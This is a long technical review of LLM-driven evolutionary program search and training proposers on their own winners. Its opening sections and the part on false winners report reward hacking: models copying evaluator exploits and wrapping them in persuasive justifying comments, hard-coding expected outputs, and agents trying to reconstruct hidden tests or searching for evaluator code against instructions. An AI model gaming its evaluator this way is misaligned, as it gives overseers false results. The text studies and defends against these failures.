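On the full set of problems, honest solutions usually displaced the exploits. The researchers classed a problem as hard for a model if the model solved it honestly in at most four of eight attempts. On these problems, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 kept using the configuration-file exploit at high rates to the end of the chain, and the early-exit exploit became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains than it had been at the start.

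The code in those chains changed as it spread. Gemma's original exploit was usually the whole program. Later versions placed it inside otherwise normal code, with comments explaining why it was needed, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive with each step. Programs from the sixth step also spread better than the originals. With 10 examples, they raised the exploit rate of a clean Gemini 3.1 Pro to 83.2%, compared with 14.7% for Gemma's own programs. For Qwen3-235B the rates were 87.1% and 15.6%. This happened without any change to the models' weights. The evaluator passed the exploits on, and the more persuasive versions were presumably copied more often.

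Stray comments can also build up in an ordinary search. Late in the AlphaEvolve run on probes, Kramár and colleagues noticed that the best programs contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". They attribute these to a prompt that asked the model for crazy ideas. Comments do not affect how a program runs, so an evaluator that only runs the code scores a program the same with or without them.

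### The propagation factor

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for a rare exploit to become more common. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing programs at one step, and assume x is small. The model receives k of these programs, drawn at random, as examples. The chance that exactly one is an exploit is about kx, and the chance of two or more is negligible. Let θ₁ be the probability that the model writes an exploit when exactly one of its examples is an exploit. (θ₁ is unrelated to the weights θ.) Let u₀ be the probability that the model writes a program that passes the evaluator without an exploit when none of its examples is an exploit.

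At the next step, exploits make up about kxθ₁ of all answers, and other passing programs make up about u₀. The new share of exploits is therefore

x′ ≈ kθ₁x / u₀ = Rx, where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

A rare exploit becomes more common at each step if the propagation factor R is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 when u₀ is 0.4, and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 when u₀ is 0.8. An exploit that starts at 1% would reach about 3% after five steps in the first case and fall to about 0.1% in the second. The model is equally likely to copy an exploit in both cases, but in the second it produces more honest solutions, which dilute the exploits. This helps to explain why exploits survived mainly on hard problems.

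The researchers estimated R directly for two Gemini models by giving them one exploit and four honest programs as examples. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploit came with a justification and below 1 when it didn't. This fits the chains, where exploits became much more common between the second and third steps as justifications spread. In every other combination tested, R was below 1 and the exploits declined.

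A further experiment tested the dilution effect by adding honest solutions to Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard-problem chains. The formula predicted that the exploits would start to decline once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. With none added, the exploits spread. At 36% they persisted, at 53% they declined, and at 69% they had disappeared from all three chains by the third step. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the experiment varied the supply of honest solutions directly, and the results roughly matched the prediction.

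The formula applies only when exploits are rare. A model may be much more likely to copy an exploit that appears in three of its five examples than one that appears in a single example, so a common exploit can keep spreading even when R is below 1. The derivation also assumes that the model never writes an exploit without seeing one. If it writes one unprompted with a small probability θ₀, the share of exploits settles near (θ₀/u₀) / (1 − R) when R is below 1. With R at 0.625, that is about 2.7 times the share the model would produce without copying.

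Chance also affects whether an exploit spreads. Suppose R is 1.25 and a step consists of 250 attempts, of which about 100 pass and one is an exploit. The expected number of exploits at the next step is 1.25, but there is about a 29% chance of none. In Hu and colleagues' chains, the exploit would then be gone. In an archive that keeps older programs, it could still spread at a later step.

Reviewing programs before they enter the archive lowers R. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of exploits and a fraction a_N of other passing programs, R is multiplied by a_H / a_N. A reviewer that accepted 20% of exploits and 90% of other passing programs would reduce an R of 3.40 to about 0.76, if its decisions did not depend on which examples the model had seen.

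### Archives that sample by score

The theorem assumes that every passing program is equally likely to appear in the next prompt. This assumption fit the contest problems, where a program either passes or fails. But evolutionary archives usually favour high-scoring programs, and an exploit can score far above any legitimate program.

The derivation is easy to extend if one makes a further assumption. Suppose that the archive is w times as likely to show a given exploit as a given honest program. While exploits are rare, the chance that a prompt contains one is then about wkx, so the propagation factor becomes

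R_w ≈ wkθ₁ / u₀.

Under FunSearch's rule, an exploit that scores 10 points more than the honest programs at a temperature of 10 has a w of about 2.7. In the example where R was 0.625, this raises R_w to about 1.7, so an exploit that would have died out spreads instead. Any w above 1.6 would make it spread. Honest success therefore gives less protection in an archive that samples by score, unless the honest programs score about as well as the exploit.

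Hu and colleagues did not test such an archive, and it would differ from their chains in other ways. The examples in their experiments were solutions to other problems, so a model had to transfer the exploit to a new problem. In an evolutionary search, the exploit already works on the current task, and the model may be editing the program that contains it. This makes copying easier, which would raise θ₁. However, the share of exploits would grow more slowly in an archive that keeps all its old programs than in a chain that replaces them at every step. The grid and islands described above can also hold an exploit back for a time by limiting how often it appears.

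If the exploits are removed from the prompts, the effect should disappear. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this when they estimated u₀. The two Gemini models made eight attempts at each problem with five honest programs as examples and produced no confirmed exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro had copied exploits in most of its submissions when the examples came from the configuration-file source.

### A search with few exploits

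Exploits do not appear in every frozen search. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each island has its own agent, a language model that keeps one long conversation throughout the search. Between official evaluations, the agent can write and run experiments on its current program. The researchers compared the system with OpenEvolve and with a version that could not run experiments. The tasks were packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, and the evaluator used test cases hidden from the models.

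Peng and colleagues then audited all 90 runs for attempts to access the evaluator or the hidden test cases. They searched the code, outputs and model reasoning for suspicious patterns and read every match. Of the 131 failed evaluations, 120 produced error messages that revealed where the evaluator was stored, but no program used that information. In three cases, an agent tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases from its scores and failed. In two runs of the version without experiments, programs used error messages to send results of their own calculations back to the model, but these results contained no hidden data.

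The models tried to exploit the evaluation somewhat more often on a second set of tasks, finding the equation behind a set of measurements. In six runs of the version without experiments, they tried to extract values from the evaluation, and one agent in the full system searched the computer for the evaluator's source code despite an instruction to stay in its own folder. None of these attempts succeeded. In an earlier run, however, a program had found the training data after an error message revealed a location. The researchers then restricted the error messages and repeated the runs of that version, so the final count of zero successes partly reflects this fix.

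The audit covered access to files and hidden data, so it could have missed an exploit of some other weakness in the scoring. A serious one is unlikely in the packing and scheduling tasks, because AgenticEvolve's programs also did best on new test cases. However, all three models in the study were small and inexpensive. The models that copied exploits most in Hu and colleagues' experiments were much more capable, so the same search with a stronger model might turn out differently.

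AgenticEvolve's archive carried code between islands. In the 30 packing and scheduling runs of the full system, the agents read 242 of the 909 programs it offered them from neighbouring islands. They submitted 215 programs after reading one from another island, and 36 of these were exact copies of a program they had read.

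## Fine-tuning a proposer on its winners: expert iteration and self-improving program synthesis

Training a model on winning programs makes it more likely to write similar ones, even without examples in its prompt. The usual method is expert iteration, which comes from research on board games.

### From Hex to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", suggests moves instantly. A tree search, the "expert", runs 10,000 simulations from the current position, using those suggestions to choose which continuations to explore, and picks the move it explored most. The network is then trained to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next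 search.

The method works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. The search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Late in training, the network alone played better than the full search had earlier. The rules of Hex determine the winner, so no false wins could enter the training data. In program search, a flawed evaluator can let them in.

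Language-model versions often replace the tree search with sampling and a filter. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. It reached 72.5% with an extra step called "rationalization", in which the model was shown the correct answers to questions it had missed and wrote reasoning that led to them. The researchers then trained on that reasoning as if the model had not seen the answers. STaR is still a common baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

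*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 maths problems, or 64 answers to each of 2,342 programming problems. They trained on the answers that matched the known solution or passed the tests, and the resulting models did better than models trained on human-written solutions.

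### The algorithm line by line

With d for a task and a for an answer, as before, the simplest version is:

```
θ₀ = the starting model
for round i = 1, 2, …, N:
    sample   draw K answers a from model θᵢ₋₁ for each task d
    score    r(d, a) = 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails
    filter   Dᵢ = all pairs (d, a) with r(d, a) = 1
    train    θᵢ = the weights that maximize Σ log π_θ(a | d) over Dᵢ
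```

The training line is ordinary fine-tuning. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so log π_θ(a | d) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and training raises the probability of each token given the task and the tokens before it. Dᵢ contains no failed answers, so a task the model never solves contributes nothing. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 answers per problem so that easy tasks would not dominate the data.

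Without such a limit, and with unlimited samples, the training step aims at the distribution

q(a | d) = r(d, a) π_θ(a | d) / Σ_b r(d, b) π_θ(b | d),

where the sum runs over all possible answers b. This is the old model's distribution with the failures removed. The passing answers keep their relative proportions, so if the model writes one exploit for every four honest passes, the training set has the same ratio.

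Singh and colleagues derive the procedure from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. If every step were exact, the average log-probability of passing could never fall from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training tasks, as scored by the evaluator. On the programming problems, success on the training set rose again in the second round while success on new problems fell, probably because the model overfitted.

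### Which weights, which winners and which tasks

The algorithm leaves several choices open, and systems make them differently. The table includes two program synthesis systems, CodeIt and SOAR.

| System | Weights at the start of each round | Winners used for training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration for Hex | Restart from scratch | New ones only, or old and new | One game |
| STaR | Restart from the original model | New ones only | Thousands of questions of one type |
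| ReST-EM | Restart from the base model | New ones only | Thousands of problems in one field |
| CodeIt | Continue from the last round | Old and new | 400 puzzles, plus 400 with hand-written solutions |
| SOAR | Restart from the same model | Old and new | 400 puzzles |

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from fresh weights each round with continuing from the last round's weights. The two models did about equally well on problems like those in training, but the restarted model did much better on a separate programming test. Restarting doesn't necessarily remove an exploit, though. SOAR selects its training data from an archive of all earlier rounds, so an exploit in that archive can enter the new weights. If training continues from the last round's weights, an exploit could also survive in them after someone deletes it from the data.

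Old winners are useful because they take a lot of computation to produce and a model can forget what it learned from them. In the board game Hex, Anthony and colleagues got much better results when they kept old moves in the training data, and keeping all of them seemed slightly better than keeping only the most recent 243,000.

A model trained on a single problem, as in TTT-Discover, can raise its score by learning one program, while training on hundreds of tasks favours habits that work on many of them. These may include bad habits, such as copying expected outputs into the code. Training can also affect performance on tasks outside the training set. Singh and colleagues tested their models on 23 varied reasoning tasks and found no major losses, and training on maths or code brought some gains when the models wrote out their reasoning.

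### Hindsight relabelling

Expert iteration stalls when almost no candidate programs pass. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then apply it to a new input. It uses hindsight relabelling, which treats a program that fails its task as a correct solution to a different task, defined by the outputs the program actually produces.

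Suppose a task uses lists of numbers instead of grids, and the intended rule is to reverse the list. The examples are 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 and 4 5 9 → 9 5 4. The model writes a program that moves the first number to the end, which gives 2 3 1 and 5 9 4. Relabelling replaces the example outputs with these, so the new training example has the prompt "1 2 3 → 2 3 1, 4 5 9 → 5 9 4" and the program as its correct answer. The model learns from code that matches its examples, even though the program doesn't solve the original task.

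Which programs count as winners therefore depends on the labelling rule. Here are four programs for the same task, with 7 2 4 as a held-out input whose correct output is 4 2 7:

| Program | Output for 7 2 4 | Fits both examples | Also fits the held-out answer | Winner after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 4 2 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sort, largest first | 7 4 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
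| Return a stored output for each example, otherwise the input | 7 2 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Move the first number to the end | 2 4 7 | No | No | Yes |

Relabelling does not repair the second and third programs. They reproduce the original example outputs, so their relabelled prompt is the same as the original prompt, and the model learns the wrong answer to it.

CodeIt trained a 220-million-parameter model to write programs in a special language for grid puzzles. Over the whole run, it solved 59 of 400 evaluation puzzles. A version trained only on programs that fitted every example solved 42, the same number as a method that randomly changed hand-written programs. CodeIt trained more often on programs that got more of the real examples right. Without this preference, the final model alone solved 38 puzzles instead of 49, but the total solved at any point in the run fell only from 59 to 58.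 The model could apparently no longer produce some solutions that were still in the stored data.

### SOAR

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, combined relabelling with evolutionary search in a system called SOAR. The programs are in ordinary Python, and the models range from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each round of search has two steps for every task:

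1. In the sampling step, the model sees the examples and the test input and writes 3,000 programs independently.
2. In the refinement step, the system repeatedly picks an earlier program, shows the model where its outputs were wrong and asks for a repair. It favours programs that got more examples right but sometimes tries neglected ones. This step also produces 3,000 programs, which can themselves become parents.

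To choose an answer, SOAR groups the programs by the grid they produce for the test input and gives more weight to programs that fit the examples. It submits the two grids with the most total weight, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

With 6,000 programs for each of 400 training tasks, Pourcel and colleagues had 2.4 million relabelled examples, too many to train on. They kept at most 50 per task, half from the best-scoring programs and half from the worst. They also included up to 50 repairs per task that turned a wrong program into a correct one. In each round they trained an adapter on this data, starting again from the same model.

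The choice of data made a modest difference. Without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the training tasks by sampling alone. This rose to 34.7% after fine-tuning on correct programs only, 32.4% with relabelled programs chosen at random, and 36.5% with the mixture of best and worst. The mixture's lead over correct programs was about seven tasks, and the models had been trained on data from these same tasks. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes a three-month attempt to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. Trelis found no clear benefit from relabelling, but its comparisons were too noisy to rule one out.

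What a model learned from repairs evidently also helped it write programs from scratch. A model trained only on repairs solved 39.2% of the training tasks by sampling, more than a model trained only on sampled programs did. Training on both gave 39.8% for sampling and 44.4% for the full search, compared with 34.8% for the full search without training. Bad habits might carry over in the same way.

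### Gains by round and model size

Over four rounds, the share of training tasks solved rose by 27 percentage points for the 7B-parameter model, 24 for the 14B, 20 for the 32B, 19 for the 72B and 22 for the 123B. The smaller models improved fastest in the early rounds, and gains tended to slow later. The programs for solved tasks became more alike with each round. On unsolved tasks, variety fell after the first round and then levelled off.

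Results on the 400 test tasks show more clearly how much general skill the models learned. The table gives the percentage of these tasks solved with 6,000 attempts each.

| Model size | Untrained | Trained on its own search data | Trained on data from all five models | After two more rounds on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.25 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.25 |
| 14 billion | 19.87 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.75 |
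| 32 billion | 25.25 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.38 |
| 72 billion | 25.62 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.88 |
| 123 billion | 26.25 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.50 |

The pooled data produced the largest gain for four of the five models. The pool drew on more rounds as well as more models, so the other models may not account for all of that gain. Still, much of SOAR's improvement did not come from a model learning from its own search. An exploit found by one model could also spread to the other four through the pool.

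The final column shows scores after test-time training. SOAR had no correct answers for the test tasks, so it chose programs by their fit to the visible examples and by the vote on the test output, then relabelled the programs and trained on them. This added 3 to 5 points. Combining the programs from all five models raised the final score to 52%.

### Comparison with more search

Training uses extra compute, so a fair comparison gives the untrained model a larger search. A training token takes about three times as much compute as a generated one, but each task supplies at most 100 training examples against 6,000 generated programs, so fine-tuning adds only about 5%. Pourcel and colleagues therefore compared one round of training with 12,600 attempts by the untrained model. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did much better, partly because the untrained model's search had stopped improving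 after about 5,200 attempts.

That comparison covers only the first round. The final models also benefited from several rounds of search by all five models, and no untrained model was given an equivalent amount of search. Trelis makes a similar objection to the gains from test-time training. A model trained on programs from 6,000 attempts may look far better than the old one when each gets 32 new attempts, but this comparison leaves out the original 6,000. If those attempts have already produced a rare correct program, the user can submit it without any training. Training is then most useful if the model will face other tasks, or if the trained model finds programs that more sampling from the old one would have missed.

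*Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) found that search with training beat search alone for the same number of predictions per task, though the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 test tasks. A stronger frozen model can also outweigh the benefit of training. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again swapping Python* (Berman) reports that an evolutionary search using Grok-4 to write rules in English scored 79.6% on the original ARC-AGI.

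Pourcel and colleagues suggest that SOAR could improve FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, but they tested it only on ARC-AGI. An open-ended problem, such as finding a large cap set, has no example outputs to replace, so relabelling would have to work differently. EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train on scores with reinforcement learning instead.

### False winners

A false winner is a candidate that the labelling rule accepts although it does not do the intended task. Some are lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues' common-sense questions had five options, so a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time, however bad the reasoning. Sampling more randomly produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless and learning stalled. Rationalization carries a similar risk, because a model given the answer can produce a bad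 argument for it. Singh and colleagues found in early experiments that rationalization substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

In program synthesis, a few examples often fit several rules. Sorting the list in the example above is an honest mistake, but storing the expected outputs is an exploit. Pourcel and colleagues found such exploits among SOAR's solutions, including a program that checked the size of the grid and returned a stored pattern for each size. They do not say how common these exploits were or whether training made them more common. In Trelis's experiments, about 5–20% of programs contained hard-coded outputs.

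Pourcel and colleagues recommend removing any program whose code contains one of its own outputs. Trelis found that this check misses programs that store an output in several pieces. Language models and embedding models did not help detect these programs, so the Trelis team built a small classifier based on features of the code. They used it to filter the training data and to give suspect programs less weight in the vote. Suspect programs kept some weight because hard-coded programs sometimes gave the right answer.

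Checking held-out answers is a more direct defence. Suppose 10% of a model's programs store the visible outputs and 1% solve the task. If the filter checks only the visible examples, 10 of every 11 winners are false. If it also checks an answer withheld from the model, almost all the false winners fail. On an easier task, where 60% of programs solve it and 10% still store the outputs, only one winner in seven would be false without the held-out answer. False winners are therefore most common on tasks where correct solutions are rare, and limiting the number of winners per problem gives those tasks a larger share of the training data.

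SOAR uses held-out answers for its training tasks to decide which repairs are correct. These answers protect its relabelled data less, because there a program only has to rank near the top. On a hard task with three visible examples and one held-out answer, a program that stores the three visible outputs gets three of the four right, and it could rank first if no program solves the task. In test-time training, where there are no held-out answers, the same program would have a perfect score. The vote gives some protection if such programs disagree about the test output, but Pourcel and colleagues warn that these programs can also distort the vote.

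CodeIt never uses held-out answers in training, even for tasks that have them. Its domain-specific language probably makes it harder to write out a whole grid, but a wrong rule that fits the visible examples can still enter the training data.

Held-out answers expose a program that cannot produce them, but they do not fix faulty scoring code. The configuration-file exploit in Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, would also have made hidden tests report passes if they were run in the same folder, and expert iteration would have trained on the exploit as a success.

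## Reinforcement learning inside evolutionary search, compared with frozen proposers

Expert iteration trains only on answers that pass, and usually treats them all as equally good. An open-ended problem such as circle packing has no pass mark, and a small rise in the score can be the whole point of the search. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. The model writes a batch of answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training step gives each answer a number A, called its advantage. It then changes the weights by

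θ ← θ + η Σ A(a) ∇ log π_θ(a | d, s, c),

where η is a small step size and ∇ log π_θ is the direction that makes answer a more likely. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. Expert iteration is the special case in which A is 1 for winners and 0 for everything else.

EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover all combine reinforcement learning with an archive. They turn scores into training signals in different ways, and the choice greatly affects how much the training improves the search.

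### EvoTune: learning from pairs

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, added training to a search modelled on FunSearch. Each prompt shows two earlier programs with their scores, and the model writes several new ones. At regular intervals, the system trains the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. It builds the pairs as follows:

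1. It takes the working programs that came from one prompt and splits them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.
2. It pairs members of the two halves at random.
3. It adds pairs that match a failed program with a working one.
4. It drops pairs whose better program scores below a threshold.

For a prompt x and an answer y, let u = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which measures how much more likely the trained model is to write y than the base model. For a pair with winner y₊ and loser y₋, the loss is

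−log σ(β f′(u₊) − β f′(u₋)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how closely the model stays to the base model. In ordinary DPO, f′(u) = log u + 1, so the model can always lower the loss by making the winner still more likely. EvoTune uses f′(u) = −1/u, which comes from a different measure of distance between models, the forward KL divergence. Raising a winner above its original probability can then add at most β to the difference in the brackets. This weakens the incentive to pile probability onto a few winning programs. On bin packing with a Llama model, EvoTune's version found better programs than ordinary DPO and more programs with distinct scores, though both beat the frozen search.

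DPO uses only which of the two programs scored higher, so a winner that scores twice as high as the loser counts no more than one that scores 1% higher. Each training phase starts from the base weights and uses good programs from the whole run, so results carry over between phases through the archive rather than through the trained weights.

Surina and colleagues tested three small models on three tasks: packing items into as few bins as possible, finding short routes between cities (the travelling salesman problem), and fitting blocks onto a grid ("flatpack"). The table gives the distance from the optimum after 22,400 programs. Each figure is the average for the 50 best programs over ten runs.

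| Model | Bin packing: frozen, trained | Travelling salesman: frozen, trained | Flatpack: frozen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.35, 3.73 | 2.565, 2.554 | 0.148, 0.126 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.60, 3.12 | 2.583, 2.551 | 0.125, 0.115 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 3.33, 3.18 | 2.534, 2.504 | 0.111, 0.105 |

Training helped in all nine cases, and the programs found with training also did better on new instances of the same problems. Each figure is based on ten runs, which makes this the best replicated comparison of trained and frozen search in this section. But the choice of model mattered more than training, since the frozen Granite model outperformed the trained Llama model on all three tasks.

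Training reduced the number of programs needed to match or beat the frozen models. On bin packing, the trained Llama model had a gap of 4.11 after 16,000 programs, better than the frozen model's 4.35 after 22,400. The trained Granite model had a gap of 3.32 after 16,000 programs, and the frozen one had 3.33 after 22,400, so training saved about 6,400 programs. These counts exclude the compute used for training, which Surina and colleagues call an open question.

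Almost every training run raised the average score of the model's programs, but raising the scores of the best programs took much more careful tuning. ReST-EM, the expert iteration method described earlier, did worse than DPO and was more sensitive to its settings.

### ThetaEvolve: training at every step

The system in *ThetaEvolve*, from November 2025, updates its model continuously. At each step it draws 32 parents from a database of up to 10,000 programs and asks for 16 edits of each, which gives 512 new programs. It then trains the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

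A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four edits of one parent score 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.4, the best edit has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If the best edit had scored 2.0004, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO can therefore learn from very small improvements, but it can also turn noise in the scores into a strong training signal.

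ThetaEvolve limits how far a single update can move the model, but it has no KL penalty to keep the model close to the original over a long run.

The reward is usually the evaluator's score, which the system rescales on tasks where scores fall in a narrow range. Answers that fail get fixed penalties: −0.4 for a reply with no edit, −0.3 for an edit that changes nothing, −0.2 for a program that produces no solution and −0.1 for an invalid solution. The −0.3 penalty also applies to a copy of any program already in the database, because the model could otherwise earn a high reward by memorizing and resubmitting the best one. The developers also keep the evaluation code in a file that the programs cannot edit.

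They ran each version three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. The tasks included circle packing, finding a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest determinant (the "Hadamard" task), and two autocorrelation inequalities, where the goal is to find a function that proves the tightest bound on a mathematical constant. The table gives average scores, and the arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

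| Model and task | Trained | Frozen, same number of steps | Frozen, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, circle packing ↑ | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| 1.5B, third autocorrelation ↓ | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| 1.5B, Hadamard ↑ | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| 8B, circle packing ↑ | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| 8B, third autocorrelation ↓ | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
| 8B, Hadamard ↑ | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
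| 8B, second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

The longer frozen runs had three times as many steps as the trained runs for the small model and about one and a half times as many for the larger one. Trained models did better than frozen ones in every comparison at equal steps and in six of seven against the longer frozen runs. The exception was the small model on the Hadamard task, where the longer frozen runs had the better average, although the best single run still came from a trained model.

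The paper gives two different budgets for the small model's circle-packing result. One table lists 307,200 programs for both the trained and the frozen system. The main results instead give the trained score at step 200, after 102,400 programs, and the frozen score at step 600, after 307,200. If the main results are right, the trained system reached the higher score with a third of the programs. Scores also varied a lot between runs, and the best trained run reached 2.523 compared with an average of 2.350.

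ThetaEvolve also reports a mistake in AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality. The inequality depends on the largest absolute value of a curve, but the code took the absolute value of the curve's maximum, so it ignored deep negative dips. AlphaEvolve's record function scores substantially worse under the correct formula. ThetaEvolve uses the corrected code. Training with the original code would have rewarded the model for functions with such dips.

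### Whether the model learned to search

The archive improves while the model trains, so a higher score cannot be attributed to the model's learning alone. To separate the two effects, *ThetaEvolve* froze the 1.5-billion-parameter model from step 150 of its best circle-packing run and started new searches with it.

On circle packing, the trained checkpoint improved faster than both the original model and the runs where training was still under way. Its best score was higher than the original model's but slightly below the full training run's. On two tasks it had never trained on, its average results were clearly better than the original model's and often matched those of models trained on those tasks. Its best results on these two tasks improved only slightly.

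Training on one problem therefore changed how the model searched on others, which shows that a narrow search can change the weights in a general way. The test for an exploit-finding tendency makes the same comparison, but measures the exploit rate instead of ordinary search performance.

It is less certain how general the learned skill is. The new tasks were also mathematical optimization problems in Python, with the same prompts and edit format, so the model might have learned little more than how to use that format. To check, the developers trained a model on the third autocorrelation inequality with a reward of 1 for any reply that contained a real edit, whatever its score. Learning the format was evidently not enough to improve results, because that model averaged 1.678, slightly worse than the frozen model's 1.677. Training on real scores gave 1.641.

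This control also rewarded programs that crashed, so it does not rule out another simple explanation, that the model did better merely because it had learned to write fewer broken programs. The developers also did not try the format-trained model on new tasks. They chose the checkpoint from the best of three runs, which may make the transfer look stronger than it would be for a typical run.

In a second control, training always started from the initial program instead of from the archive. This did much worse than ThetaEvolve, and even worse than the frozen model with an archive. If a model almost never writes an advanced program in one attempt, training has few such programs to reinforce. The archive breaks the problem into smaller improvements that the model can make often enough to learn from.

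### TTT-Discover: training for the best answer

Most reinforcement learning aims for a model that does well on average, because people will use the model many times. A search needs only one excellent answer, and nobody minds if the rest are poor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed TTT-Discover (January 2026) around this difference. It trains an adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on a single problem. For each parent program s, it maximizes the entropic objective

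J_β(θ) = log E[e^(βR(a))],

where E is the average over answers a that the model writes for that parent. Exponentials grow quickly, so the highest rewards dominate the average. Dividing J by β gives the ordinary average reward as β approaches 0 and the maximum reward as β becomes very large.

With β = 1, a model that always scores 5 would have a J of 5. A model that scores 10 once in a hundred answers and 0 otherwise would have an average score of only 0.1, but its J would be log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 5.4. The entropic objective therefore ranks the second model higher, which is the right ranking for a search because a hundred answers from that model will probably include a 10.

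The advantage that follows from this objective is

A(a) = w(a) − 1 − λ log(π_θ(a) / π_θ₀(a)), with w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / E[e^(βR)].

The last term, the KL anchor, lowers the advantage of an answer that has become more likely than it was under the original weights θ₀. At λ = 0.1, the value used for most problems, the anchor lowers the advantage of an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely by about 0.7. This is small compared with the advantage of an outstanding answer, so the anchor restrains drift without preventing the model from specializing.

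No single value of β worked throughout a run. A large β made early training unstable, while a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each parent. It raises β until the weighted answers differ from the unweighted ones by a KL divergence of ln 2, the same divergence as ignoring half the answers and weighting the rest equally. If one of the model's 64 answers for a parent is better than the other 63, and those are tied, it gets about 31% of the total weight, or 20 times an equal share, however small or large its lead. An exploit that appears once among 64 ordinary answers therefore gets as much weight as a breakthrough would.

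To choose parents, TTT-Discover adapts a rule from game-playing programs, called PUCT:

score(s) = Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the highest reward that any direct child of s has reached, and P(s) is larger for programs that rank higher in the archive. n(s) is the number of times the system has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the strength of the second term. The rule favours programs whose children scored well, but it also lets the system try programs it has rarely expanded. A run costs about $500.

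### Wins, ties and losses

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used plain sampling to draw 25,600 answers from the frozen model, the same number as TTT-Discover used. On some problems, they also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of answers. The table compares these results with those of TTT-Discover and with the best result at the time.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Plain sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
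|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380924 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.50314 (ThetaEvolve) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.9610 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-processor kernel, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 (human) | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net contest ↑ | 566,997 (human) | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
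| Production-planning contest, millions ↑ | 848.37 (ALE-Agent) | 772.43 | – | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from cell data ↑ | 0.64 (human) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The kernel is the clearest win, since neither plain sampling nor the best human entry came close. On Erdős's problem, plain sampling already beat AlphaEvolve, so the stronger model and large sample account for part of the gain over it. On the cell data, OpenEvolve got almost all the improvement without training. Both contest wins were by tiny margins, and the fishing-net run started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

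TTT-Discover did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality and matched the best known circle packings. On a second kernel task, its programs were no faster than the best human entry on any of three machines.

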